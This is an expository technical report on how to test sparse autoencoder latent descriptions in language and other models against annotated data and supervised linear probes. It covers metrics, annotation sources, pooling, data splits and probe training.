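# Checking what a sparse autoencoder latent represents against annotated data and supervised probes

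## What the check compares

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained to break the internal activity of another network, usually a language model, into parts a person can understand, called latents. A single SAE has thousands or even millions of latents, and people give each one a short description of when it is active, such as "words starting with S" or "text in Arabic script". These descriptions can be wrong. One way to test a description is to run the model and the SAE on text already labeled with the correct answers, and count how often the latent is right. The tester then trains a simple classifier to detect the same concept from the same model's internal activity, and measures how much better it does.

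Latent descriptions have begun to matter outside research. Anthropic experimented with SAE latents as a practical tool in the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. If a latent described as "harmful requests" fires on only some kinds of harmful request, an assessor who relies on it would be reassured when it doesn't fire, even though that is little evidence that a request is harmless.

### Activations, latents and descriptions

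A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each position in the list is a neuron, and a neuron seldom has a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations, which is a weighted mix of neurons.

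Researchers use an SAE to look for those directions. In a common version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, an encoder turns the activations into latent values and a decoder turns them back:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

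Here $x$ is the vector of activations for one token, $z$ holds one number for each latent, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of $x$. The $b$ terms are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A latent fires on a token when its number in $z$ is above zero. Each latent has an encoder direction (its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction (its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which it adds to the reconstruction. The two can differ, so a latent can add a concept's direction to the reconstruction without detecting that concept well.

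Training makes the reconstruction error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ small while keeping most of $z$ at zero. The baseline does this with a penalty on the sum of the latent values. Gao and colleagues preferred a more direct method, TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero. The average number of latents active on one input is the SAE's L0, and a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Dictionaries are large all the same: Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 131,072 latents on a layer of only 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. (Many papers call latents "features".)

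A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without any reference to letters, languages or grammar. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that no ground-truth labels exist for what a language model represents internally, so researchers optimise sparsity and reconstruction instead. After training, another language model now usually writes descriptions of the latents. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran SAEs over 10 million tokens of text and collected the places where each latent fired. They showed a language model 40 of these snippets per latent, each 32 tokens long with the firing tokens marked, and asked for a short description. They put the cost at about $200 per million latents. A second step scores each description by having a language model guess from it which snippets in a new set make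 the latent fire.

### Why the activating examples can mislead

People often describe a latent using the examples that activate it most strongly. Paulo and colleagues found that this yields concise descriptions that fit those examples but don't cover the latent's other activations. Sampling evenly across all activation strengths made some descriptions too broad to mean much.

A clear pattern among the top examples is also weaker evidence than it looks. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied neurons, not latents, in the language model BERT. Among Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages they were about historical events with dates, and in novels they were about people taking things from a pocket or a briefcase. Anyone who used only one of these datasets would have described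 the neuron clearly but wrongly. Randomly chosen directions gave patterns about as often as neurons did (27 of 33, against 20 of 25).

SAE latents are more selective than neurons, but their descriptions can also be wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a latent with the published description "third-person singular verbs" that fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. More often, the description is related to what the latent detects but is too broad. Gao and colleagues discuss a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier scoring method gave the description "stop" a high score for this unit. Such a description can pass because random snippets seldom contain the word "stop", so a test made of firing examples and random ones rarely includes the cases that would expose the error. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an informal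 attempt to measure the problem, in which language models turned descriptions into text-matching patterns. Roughly half of the descriptions were close to perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

All of these methods start from the places where the latent fired. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) instead looks for places where it should have fired and did not. The researchers gave a language model examples that activate a latent, had it write ten new texts of the same kind, and checked whether the latent fired on them. Of 1,347 latents whose descriptions had scored at least 0.9 in the usual test, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor texts were not the cause, since human raters judged 79% of a sample of the failures indistinguishable from real activating examples, compared with 83% for examples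 that did activate the latent. The 82 latents are 6% of the group, but this figure can't be taken as an estimate for a whole SAE, because the researchers had already filtered out most of the latents they sampled, in a way that may favour simple ones.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes latent 6510 in one SAE for the model Gemma 2 2B. The latent fires on most tokens that start with S, so it appears to represent "starts with S". A list of its top examples would not reveal that it doesn't fire on "short". On that token, a more specific latent for the word fires instead and carries the first-letter information, an effect called feature absorption.

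### Annotation, probe and latent

Annotated data avoids the difficulty because people choose the examples without regard to whether the latent fires on them. An annotation is the correct label for whether the concept is present in a token, text or image. A few lines of code can label first letters, while labelling sentiment or topic usually takes human judgement. Either way, the label depends only on the input, not on the model.

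A linear probe brings the model in. It is a linear classifier, usually logistic regression, that a researcher trains on the model's activations to predict the annotation:

$$p(\text{concept present}) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weight vector $w$ is the probe direction, an estimate of how the model represents the concept. The probe and the SAE take the same activations as input, so the probe's score shows how well a linear classifier can detect the concept from them when it is trained on labeled examples.

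The latent is the third item. It had no access to the annotation during training, and its answer is simply whether it fires.

### Scoring the agreement

Take an imaginary "starts with S" latent, and run it on 10,000 annotated tokens.

| | Latent fires | Latent silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token starts with S | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |
| Token starts with another letter | 80 | 8,920 | 9,000 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

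Precision is the share of the latent's firings that are correct: 720 of 800, or 0.90. Recall is the share of the concept's cases on which the latent fires: 720 of 1,000, or 0.72. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.90 \times 0.72}{0.90 + 0.72} = 0.80,$$

which stays low if either of them is low. (The real latent 6510 has an F1 of 0.81.) Plain accuracy would flatter the latent. It is right on 96.4% of the tokens, but a latent that never fired would be right on 90%.

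Low precision and low recall point to different faults in a description. According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), high recall with low precision suggests that the unit responds to something more general than the concept, or to several unrelated things. High precision with low recall suggests that it responds to something more specific, such as French nouns when the description was "French".

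Papers differ in what they treat as the prediction and what they treat as the truth, which causes confusion. Paulo and colleagues treat the description as the classifier and the latent's firings as the truth to predict. If a latent fires only on the word "stop" but misses many occurrences of it, the description "stop" has high recall and low precision, because it covers every firing but also many occurrences where the latent doesn't fire. If we instead score the latent as a detector of the word "stop", it has high precision and low recall. In this report, precision and recall describe the latent or the probe, and the annotation is the truth.

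AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly drawn positive example a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUC needs no cut-off between yes and no, so it suits a probe, which gives every token a graded score. A latent gives a score of exactly zero to every token on which it doesn't fire, so for the latent in the table, the 280 positive tokens it misses are tied with the 8,920 negative tokens on which it correctly doesn't fire. If only whether the latent fires matters, and ties count as half, its AUC is 0.86.

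Precision also depends on how common the concept is, unlike AUC. If only 1% of the tokens started with S and the latent's error rates stayed the same, its AUC and recall would not change, but its precision would fall from 0.90 to 0.45. It therefore helps to report more than one metric. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), the benchmark suite sae-probes reports AUC, F1 and accuracy for each of its 113 tasks.

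### What each agreement supports

When the probe agrees with the annotation on held-out examples, the activations contain the information in a form that a linear classifier can read. Testing the latent is then fair, since no SAE can isolate information that the activations do not contain. Chanin and colleagues acknowledge that a probe's accuracy does not establish that the model uses the information.

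Agreement between a latent and an annotation directly supports the description, at least on inputs like those in the data, but it can still be a coincidence. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) match the latents of image models to human annotations. They warn that a latent may follow an attribute only because what it encodes tends to occur with that attribute or share a background with it. To address this, they use pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird's belly changed from solid to striped. A latent that encodes the attribute should respond to the change.

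The latent and the probe can agree by picking out the same inputs or by having similar directions. Chanin and colleagues compared each first-letter probe with the encoder directions in an SAE and found that one latent, or at most a couple, matched the probe clearly better than the rest. Such a match is good evidence that the SAE has isolated whatever the probe detects, but poor evidence that the probe detects the labeled concept. For example, if all the French texts in a dataset were recipes, a probe trained to detect French might learn to detect cooking instead, and a cooking latent would match it well.

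The probe is most useful when the latent scores badly. *SAE-Audit* (2026) matched latents to 167 human-annotated attributes of clinical-trial eligibility criteria, and the best single latent for each reached an F1 of only 0.399 on average. Without a probe, we can't tell from that score whether the model barely represents the attributes or the SAE spreads them over many latents. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) includes probe scores for a model that predicts protein structure. In the main body of the network, a probe detected the shape called a strand with an F1 of 0.82, while the best single latent reached 0.51. For helices, the scores were 0.85 and 0.73. A probe given all the latents recovered about 97% of the ordinary probe's F1 there. So the model represents these shapes and the SAE preserves nearly all of the information, but the best latent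 is a mediocre detector of strands.

The probe normally scores somewhat higher than the latent, because it was trained on the labels and the latent was not. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that an SAE's reconstruction holds less information than the activations the probe uses. They also say latents are useful because an SAE can find concepts nobody has thought of, whereas a probe requires a concept chosen in advance.

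### Origins of the method

The method is older than SAEs for language models. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) applied it to image networks. They assembled a large set of images with labels for objects, parts, materials and colours, most of them precise to the pixel, and recorded where in each image a unit was most active. They scored each unit by dividing the intersection of those regions and the labelled ones by their union, and counted it as a detector if the score exceeded 0.04. They also randomly rotated one layer's activation space, which preserves all the information, and the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. A layer can therefore contain information about a concept without any single unit matching it, which is why a probe and a latent can give different results.

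Gurnee and colleagues brought the approach to language models in 2023 with k-sparse probes, which are classifiers limited to k units. They looked for over 100 concepts in seven models, and with k set to 1 the probe tests a single neuron. Later that year Bricken and colleagues tested single SAE latents against annotations that a program could compute, such as whether a token belongs to Arabic script. Arabic-script tokens made up 0.13% of the data but 81% of one latent's firings. That latent missed the common prefix "al-", on which another Arabic latent fired. In 2024 Gao and colleagues extended the test to 61 labelled datasets. For each dataset they fitted a logistic regression to every latent separately and kept the best result. They noted that the test takes little compute, but warned that it "leans on strong assumptions about what kinds of features are natural", because the experimenter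 decides in advance which concepts a good SAE should contain.

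## Choosing the annotated data, and what it cannot cover

The concepts a tester can check depend largely on which annotations already exist or are cheap to make. Common sources of annotations differ in cost, error rate and the concepts they cover.

| Source of annotation | Cost | Typical errors | Concepts it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that reads the token | Almost none | Almost none | Spelling, capitalisation, script |
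| Treebanks | High to make, free to reuse | Borderline cases, changes of convention | Grammatical categories |
| Text-classification sets | Low to reuse | Wrong answers, accidental clues | Topic, sentiment, language, profession |
| Image attribute sets | High to make, free to reuse | Attributes that tend to occur together | Visible parts, colours, patterns |
| Simulators | Low once the simulator exists | Gaps between simulation and reality | Physical quantities |
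| Language models | Grows with the amount of text | Dependence on the prompt, errors shared with the description | Almost anything one can put into words |

### Where annotations come from

Properties of the token itself are the easiest to annotate. To study first letters, Chanin and colleagues took tokens made up only of English letters, with or without a leading space, and labelled each one from its spelling. They put each token into a prompt that gives the first letters of a few other words, and recorded the model's activations at the token. The labels are almost free of error, but the prompt is unusual, so a latent that identifies first letters well there may do worse in ordinary text.

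A treebank is a collection of sentences in which linguists have marked the grammar of every word. Many treebanks follow a shared scheme called Universal Dependencies. *Universal Dependencies v2* (Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2020) reports more than 300 contributors and treebanks for 90 languages. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) used the scheme's English treebank GUM, which has 252,284 tokens from sources ranging from legal texts to social media. They also wrote a small dataset that puts 160 nouns and 20 verbs into minimal sentences such as "There is a dog" and "I walk". In these sentences, the tester knows each word's part of speech in advance and can change one word at a time.

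Treebank tags are partly conventions. Version 2 of Universal Dependencies extended the tag for auxiliary verbs to copulas, such as "is" in "the sky is blue", so the correct tag for that word depends on the version. Czech passive participles have features of both verbs and adjectives, and the scheme tags them as adjectives. A latent that fired on all Czech verbs and on these participles would lose precision against the verb tag, although grouping them is linguistically reasonable.

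Text-classification datasets have one label for each text. For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 of these datasets, all with yes-or-no labels and texts of 5 to 1,024 tokens. Some of the labels depend on circumstances outside the text, such as whether a newspaper ran a headline on its front page. These labels are cheap and accurate, but the text may not contain enough information to predict them. Other datasets contain accidental clues to the label. One SAEBench task is to recognise the programming language of a GitHub file, and Karvonen and colleagues drop the first 150 characters of each file because those characters often contain a licence notice.

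Image attribute sets work similarly, except that the annotations describe what is visible in a picture. The image models that Klotz and colleagues studied produce one vector for the whole image, so each latent has one value per image, which can be compared directly with that image's annotations.

For scientific models, a simulator can supply answers that nobody could annotate by hand. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) studies a model of data from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. The simulation includes the true direction of each neutrino, but for most concepts the researchers used quantities that the detector measures, such as the brightness of an event or the share of its light pulses that carry a certain flag. The flag marks pulses that the detector did not fully digitise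 because no neighbouring sensor picked up a signal within a microsecond. Such pulses are more likely to be noise, but the researchers point out that the flag is not a true annotation of noise. Even if a latent matched the flag perfectly, this would therefore support describing it as "flagged pulses" but not as "noise".

Measurements also need cut-offs before they can serve as yes-or-no annotations. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues count a clean event as bright if its total charge is at least 160 and as dim if it is at most 122.16, and they leave out the events in between. This gives two clearly different groups, but it also makes the test easier than it would be on all events.

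They computed the share of flagged pulses from only the pulses that the model receives, at most 127 per event. Labels for text also need to reflect what the model receives. SAEBench cuts every text to 128 tokens, which may remove the sentence that makes a long product review negative. The review is then not a fair test of either the probe or the latent.

### From whole texts and words to tokens

A latent has a value on every token, but a classification dataset has only one label per text. Suppose a 200-token film review is labeled "negative". A good latent for criticism would be inactive on most of those tokens, and scoring it token by token would count them as misses. The tester therefore has to reduce the latent's values to one number per text.

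Kantamneni and colleagues probe only the last token, as most probing studies do. By then the model has processed the whole text, so the information the probe needs has already appeared. But this method can miss relevant latents. A latent that fires on "terrible" in the middle of a review counts as inactive if it doesn't also fire on the full stop at the end. The method also gives the last character a large influence, and in one dataset of human and AI-written texts, that character itself helped predict the label.

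Pooling uses all the tokens instead. SAEBench uses mean pooling, which averages each latent over the text, leaving out padding. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses max pooling, which takes the latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Karvonen and colleagues tried both for SAEBench, mean pooling was slightly more accurate. Latent values are never negative, so both methods give a positive value if the latent fired anywhere in the text and zero if it didn't. They differ only in the size of the positive value.

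With either method, a longer text gives a latent more chances to fire by accident. A latent that fires wrongly on a random 0.1% of tokens will do so at least once in about 12% of 128-token texts and 63% of 1,000-token texts. Cutting all texts to the same length makes the comparison fair, and requiring a value above a threshold chosen on the training data makes accidental firing less common.

The probe must get the same advantage as the latent. Max pooling does not suit ordinary activations, since a single position in the vector has no particular meaning and its highest value tells us little. Kantamneni and colleagues instead trained a probe that learns which tokens to look at:

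$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t \,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot x_t)}{\sum_s \exp(q \cdot x_s)}$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector of activations at token $t$. The learned vector $q$ sets how much weight each token gets, and the learned vector $v$ detects the concept. The choice of pooling changed the results considerably. When classifiers built on latents and ordinary probes both used the last token, the latent classifiers did better on 2.2% of datasets. Max pooling the latents raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the probe could use the whole text too, so much of the apparent gain had come from using more tokens.

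Treebanks raise a different difficulty, because one word can cover several tokens. Bondielli and colleagues assign a token to a word if their positions in the text overlap by at least one character. They use the SAE's latent values at the word's leftmost token. They argue that the word's identity first becomes available to the model there, and that averaging over all the word's tokens might dilute the signal with tokens that merely continue the word.

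This choice is debatable because the model processes text from left to right, so at the first token of an unusual word it has not yet processed the rest. One SAEBench test, which changes a model's answers about cities and Nobel laureates, uses the last token of a name. A tester who is unsure can easily score both the first and last tokens.

Universal Dependencies also splits some written words into several. It treats French *au* as two words, *à* and *le*, and Spanish *dámelo* as three. A token containing *au* is then both a preposition and a determiner, and the tester has to decide how to count it.

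### Splitting the data, and how much is enough

The tester uses annotated examples to train the probe, choose the latent and score them both. The examples used for scoring must be new, but a random split of text doesn't guarantee this. For example, the word "of" appears thousands of times in a large treebank. If some occurrences are in the training data and others in the test data, a probe can do well on prepositions just by memorising words. Splitting by word type prevents this by putting all occurrences of a word in either the training data or the test data.

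For first letters, SAEBench takes its examples from the model's vocabulary, where each token appears once, and uses 80% for training and 20% for testing. But "short" and "SHORT" are separate tokens, so a strict split would put such variants in the same set.

Splitting by word type works poorly for categories such as determiners, because a few words account for nearly all cases. Bondielli and colleagues avoid this problem with a control in which they assign each word type a random tag and retrain the probe. A probe that relied only on word identity would learn the random tags as well as the real ones, so the difference between the two scores shows how much the probe learned beyond word identity.

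Choosing the latent also needs its own data. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues divided a million simulated events into five non-overlapping sets. They used 75% to train the SAE, 10% to check its reconstructions, 7% to find candidate latents, 6% to test those candidates and 2% for experiments that change the activations. They therefore tested each candidate on events they had not used to find it.

Rare concepts need a lot of data, because only positive examples count towards recall. A measured recall of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.10 with 20 positive examples and about 0.014 with 1,000. A concept present on 0.1% of tokens would have about 250 positive examples in all of GUM, before any split.

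Researchers often deal with this by making the concept more common in the test than it is in ordinary text. SAEBench keeps the share of positive examples at 20% or more, and the lowest share that Kantamneni and colleagues tried was 5%. Recall does not suffer from this, but precision becomes misleading. If $\pi$ is the share of positive examples, $r$ the latent's recall and $f$ the share of negative examples on which it fires, then

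$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The imaginary "starts with S" latent had a recall of 0.72 and fired on 0.9% of negative examples. If 20% of the examples were positive, its precision would be 0.95. Arabic script made up only 0.13% of tokens in the data of Bricken and colleagues. For a concept that rare, the same error rates would give a precision of 0.09. A tester should therefore measure $f$ on a large sample of ordinary text before relying on a latent for a rare concept.

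### Concepts without a matching annotation

Even a large collection of annotated data covers very little of an SAE. SAEBench has 35 text-classification tasks from five datasets, and some of its SAEs have about 65,000 latents. If every task selected a different latent, the tasks would test about 0.05% of them. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that concepts with reliable annotations are a small subset of what a language model represents. More tasks help, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* gives the larger number of datasets as one likely reason why a suite of 113 datasets was more reliable than the original five. But the larger suite still covers only concepts that somebody found worth annotating, so its results don't show what the other latents represent.

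A description is also tested only on the kinds of input that the annotated data contain. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. On English data alone, the descriptions "mentions of living rooms" and "the English words 'living room'" would have scored the same.

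A more fundamental limit is that people choose the categories, and the model may use others. Small language models trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello are the clearest example. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) recovered the board from such a model with a non-linear probe, after linear probes had given poor results. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a linear probe works well if the discs are annotated differently, because the model represents a disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, not as black or white. A black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so no fixed direction represents "black" throughout the game. A tester who had annotated only colour would have concluded that the model had no linear representation of the board.

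In language, nobody knows in advance where such mismatches are, so a low score for both the probe and the latent may mean only that the tester chose the wrong category.

A category can also be right but too broad or too narrow for the latent. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found two latents for the letter L, one lowercase and one uppercase. Suppose 60% of the L tokens in the data are lowercase. A perfect "lowercase l" latent would have a recall of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.75 against the annotation "starts with L", because the annotation is too broad. Klotz and colleagues describe the same problem in images, where an SAE may split "striped belly" between a latent for stripes and a latent for bellies, so that neither scores well alone.

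Annotation schemes fix this level of detail in advance. Universal Dependencies limits every language to the same list of 17 parts of speech and records finer distinctions, such as number and tense, as separate features. These features are useful when a latent has high precision and low recall. For example, if a supposed noun latent misses half of the nouns, the tester can check whether it fires on nearly all plural nouns.

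### Annotators who disagree, and language models as annotators

Human annotators make mistakes and disagree. For CoLA, a set of sentences labeled as grammatical or not, native speakers differed from the official labels 13% of the time, and a vote among three language models differed on 25%. Some of these disagreements are errors, but others may involve sentences with no clear answer.

Annotation errors do the most damage when a concept is rare. If 1% of tokens have the concept and a random 1% of all annotations are wrong, about half of the positive labels are mistakes, and a perfect latent would have a measured recall of only 0.50. When recall is low, it's worth reading a sample of the misses to check whether the latent or the annotations are wrong.

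Language models can annotate text for concepts that have no existing dataset. Jiang and colleagues use them to judge whether each text in a collection has a given property, such as asking the reader for clarification. They note that this becomes expensive for large collections and that the answers can depend on the prompt's wording.

The evidence can also be circular, because a language model usually wrote the latent's description as well. Suppose the model tends to label any text with legal vocabulary as legal advice. It would describe a latent that fires on legal vocabulary as "legal advice", and it would annotate every test text containing legal vocabulary the same way. The latent and the annotations would then agree almost perfectly, even though the description is wrong.

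When a language model writes the annotations, its judgements are treated as the correct answers. The usual automatic test of descriptions is less exposed to the model's errors, because it checks the model's predictions against the latent's actual firings.

Using a different model as the annotator reduces the risk, and so does giving it a definition of the concept written before anyone looked at the latent. A vote among several models removes mistakes that only one of them makes, but not mistakes they all make. To find those, people have to annotate at least a sample.

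### Data with fully known answers

Two artificial settings avoid annotation errors. In board-game models, a program can compute every fact about the position. In synthetic data, researchers also know which features the activations contain, because they put those features there.

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on two small models that had learned from lists of chess and Othello moves. The lists do not include the board positions, so a latent cannot detect a piece on a square just by recognising a token. They annotated every combination of piece and square, which gives 768 yes-or-no properties for chess and 128 for Othello. The F1 of the best latent for each property averaged 0.48 for chess and 0.52 for Othello, compared with 0.98 and 0.99 for linear probes.

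Mismatched categories can still explain these gaps, though annotation errors can't. Many latents depended on whose turn it was, representing "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". The researchers avoided this mismatch by using only the activations just before White's move, when "my" and "white" mean the same thing. A latent could also represent a common arrangement of several pieces, in which case it would predict each piece with high precision but low recall. Combining all latents with a precision of at least 0.95 to reconstruct whole boards raised the F1 to 0.85 for chess and 0.95 for Othello, so the SAEs had captured much more of the board than the scores of single latents suggest.

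Synthetic data removes this remaining uncertainty. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, start with 16,384 random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, each standing for one feature. For every example, they draw which features fire. Some are common and others rare, and some tend to fire together. About two thirds of the features form trees, like "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever", in which a specific feature can fire only if the more general one above it does. Each firing feature then gets a strength $c_i$, and the artificial activation is the sum

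$$x = \sum_i c_i d_i + b,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $b$ is a constant offset. On average 34 features fire at once. The SAE sees only $x$, while the tester knows exactly which features fired.

Linear probes trained on the 4,096 most common features reached an average F1 of 0.97. In the best SAEs, latents scored about 0.88 against the features they matched most closely. So latents can score lower than probes even when every annotation is correct and the activations contain every annotated category. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, which makes them more likely to mix features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they expect SAEs for language models to also have too few latents for the number of features.

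Results from these settings may not carry over to language models. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) treats Othello as a decent simple substitute for language, but reports that far more features are active at once in an Othello model than in language models. SynthSAEBench assumes that every feature is a single direction, which may be false for some concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also had to guess how many features to include, how strongly they overlap and how often they fire together, since nobody knows these values for a real model. They note that real networks may also behave in ways nobody has thought to simulate.

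Synthetic features also have no verbal meaning, so there are no descriptions to test. Synthetic data are better suited to testing the scoring methods, as the audit in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* does. We still need annotated text to find out whether "words starting with S" is the right description of a latent.

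## Training the probe that serves as the reference

The tester can train the linear probe on the annotated data. For a fair comparison, the probe and the latent need the same activations and test examples. Chanin and colleagues ran the SAEs on the activations they had recorded for their first-letter probes, and scored the SAEs and probes on the same 20% of tokens, held out from the probes' training.

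### Fitting the probe

Suppose there are $n$ training examples. For example $i$, $x_i$ is the vector of activations, $y_i$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't, and $p_i = \sigma(w \cdot x_i + b)$ is the probability that the probe gives. Logistic regression finds the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

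The first part is the log loss, which is largest for confident mistakes. A positive example adds about 0.1 to the sum if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, but 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. The last term, L2 regularisation, penalises large weights. It matters because activation vectors often have thousands of dimensions, while Kantamneni and colleagues trained on at most 1,024 examples per dataset. With fewer examples than dimensions, a linear classifier can usually fit even random labels perfectly.

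The best value of $\lambda$ varies between datasets, so testers usually choose it by cross-validation. They divide the training data into parts, train on all but one, measure the probe on the remaining part, and repeat this for each part and each candidate value. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten values and kept the one with the highest validation AUC. They measured the probe on the test set only after choosing the value. Their test sets had at least 100 examples each and 1,945 on average.

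Some researchers also standardise the activations, so that every dimension has a mean of zero and a variance of one. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this and fixes $\lambda$ at 10, a value taken from an earlier study. The resulting weights apply to the standardised activations, so the tester has to divide each weight by the standard deviation of its dimension before comparing the weights with an SAE's encoder directions.

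A tester checking one latent has no choice of layer, because the SAE works on only one. If SAEs exist for several layers, probes can help choose between them. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B because ordinary probes did best there. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) instead used layer 8 of Llama-2-7B because changing the activations there had the most effect on the model's answers.

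The token position matters too. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied how language models represent whether a statement is true, and took the activations at the full stop. At the last word, the largest differences between activations sometimes reflected the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

### Logistic regression or a difference of means

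A simpler way to get a probe direction is to subtract the average activations of the negative examples from those of the positive ones:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}.$$

Marks and Tegmark explain why the difference of means can differ from the direction that logistic regression finds. Suppose a model represents truth along the direction (1, 0) and an unrelated concept along (0.6, 0.8), and the unrelated concept varies a lot. Logistic regression would give weights close to (0.8, −0.6), because these cancel the unrelated concept (0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0). These weights classify better, but their cosine similarity with the truth direction is only 0.8. If the unrelated concept is equally common among true and false statements, the difference of means is exactly the truth direction.

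Multiplying $\theta$ by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix corrects for such overlaps. Marks and Tegmark prove that, with unlimited data and the same covariance in both classes, the resulting vector has the same direction as the one logistic regression finds.

They also tested how much each probe's direction affects the model. They trained difference-of-means and logistic regression probes on statements about cities, then shifted LLaMA-2-13B's activations along each direction while it judged false statements about Spanish words. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats false statements like true ones, the difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, though the two were about equally accurate as classifiers. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the gap almost disappeared (0.58 against 0.55).

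The difference of means includes everything that differs on average between the positive and negative examples, not just the concept. Pairs of texts that differ only in the concept reduce this problem, because whatever a pair shares cancels out. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also notes that logistic regression can separate the classes better when the difference between their means is not the best way to distinguish them.

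Logistic regression is therefore the better choice for a reference score. For comparing directions, the choice depends on whether the comparison uses the latent's encoder or decoder direction. The encoder direction, which detects the concept, is more like the logistic regression weights, while the decoder direction is closer to a difference of means.

### Why a latent rarely beats the probe

Instead of ReLU, many newer SAEs use JumpReLU, which keeps a latent's score if it exceeds a learned threshold $t$ and otherwise sets it to zero. With either function, a latent fires exactly when

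$$w_{\text{enc}} \cdot x + b_{\text{enc}} > t,$$

where $t = 0$ for ReLU and $b_{\text{enc}}$ includes any offset that the SAE subtracts from $x$ first. This is a linear classifier with weights $w_{\text{enc}}$ and offset $b_{\text{enc}} - t$. A linear probe could have had these same weights, so for any score $S$ that depends only on yes-or-no answers, such as F1,

$$\max_{w,\,b} S(w, b) \;\geq\; S(w_{\text{enc}},\, b_{\text{enc}} - t).$$

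The best linear classifier does at least as well as the latent on the data used to fit the classifier, so it is unsurprising that Chanin and colleagues found no SAE whose first-letter latents matched the probes. The informative result of such a comparison is the size of the gap.

A probe can do much better than any single latent. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained a probe that predicted the error in a neutrino's estimated direction with an AUC of 0.925, but no single latent passed their tests for that error. They point out that a probe can combine all 256 dimensions of their model's representation. A latent's encoder also has a weight for each dimension, so the difference must come from training the probe on labels.

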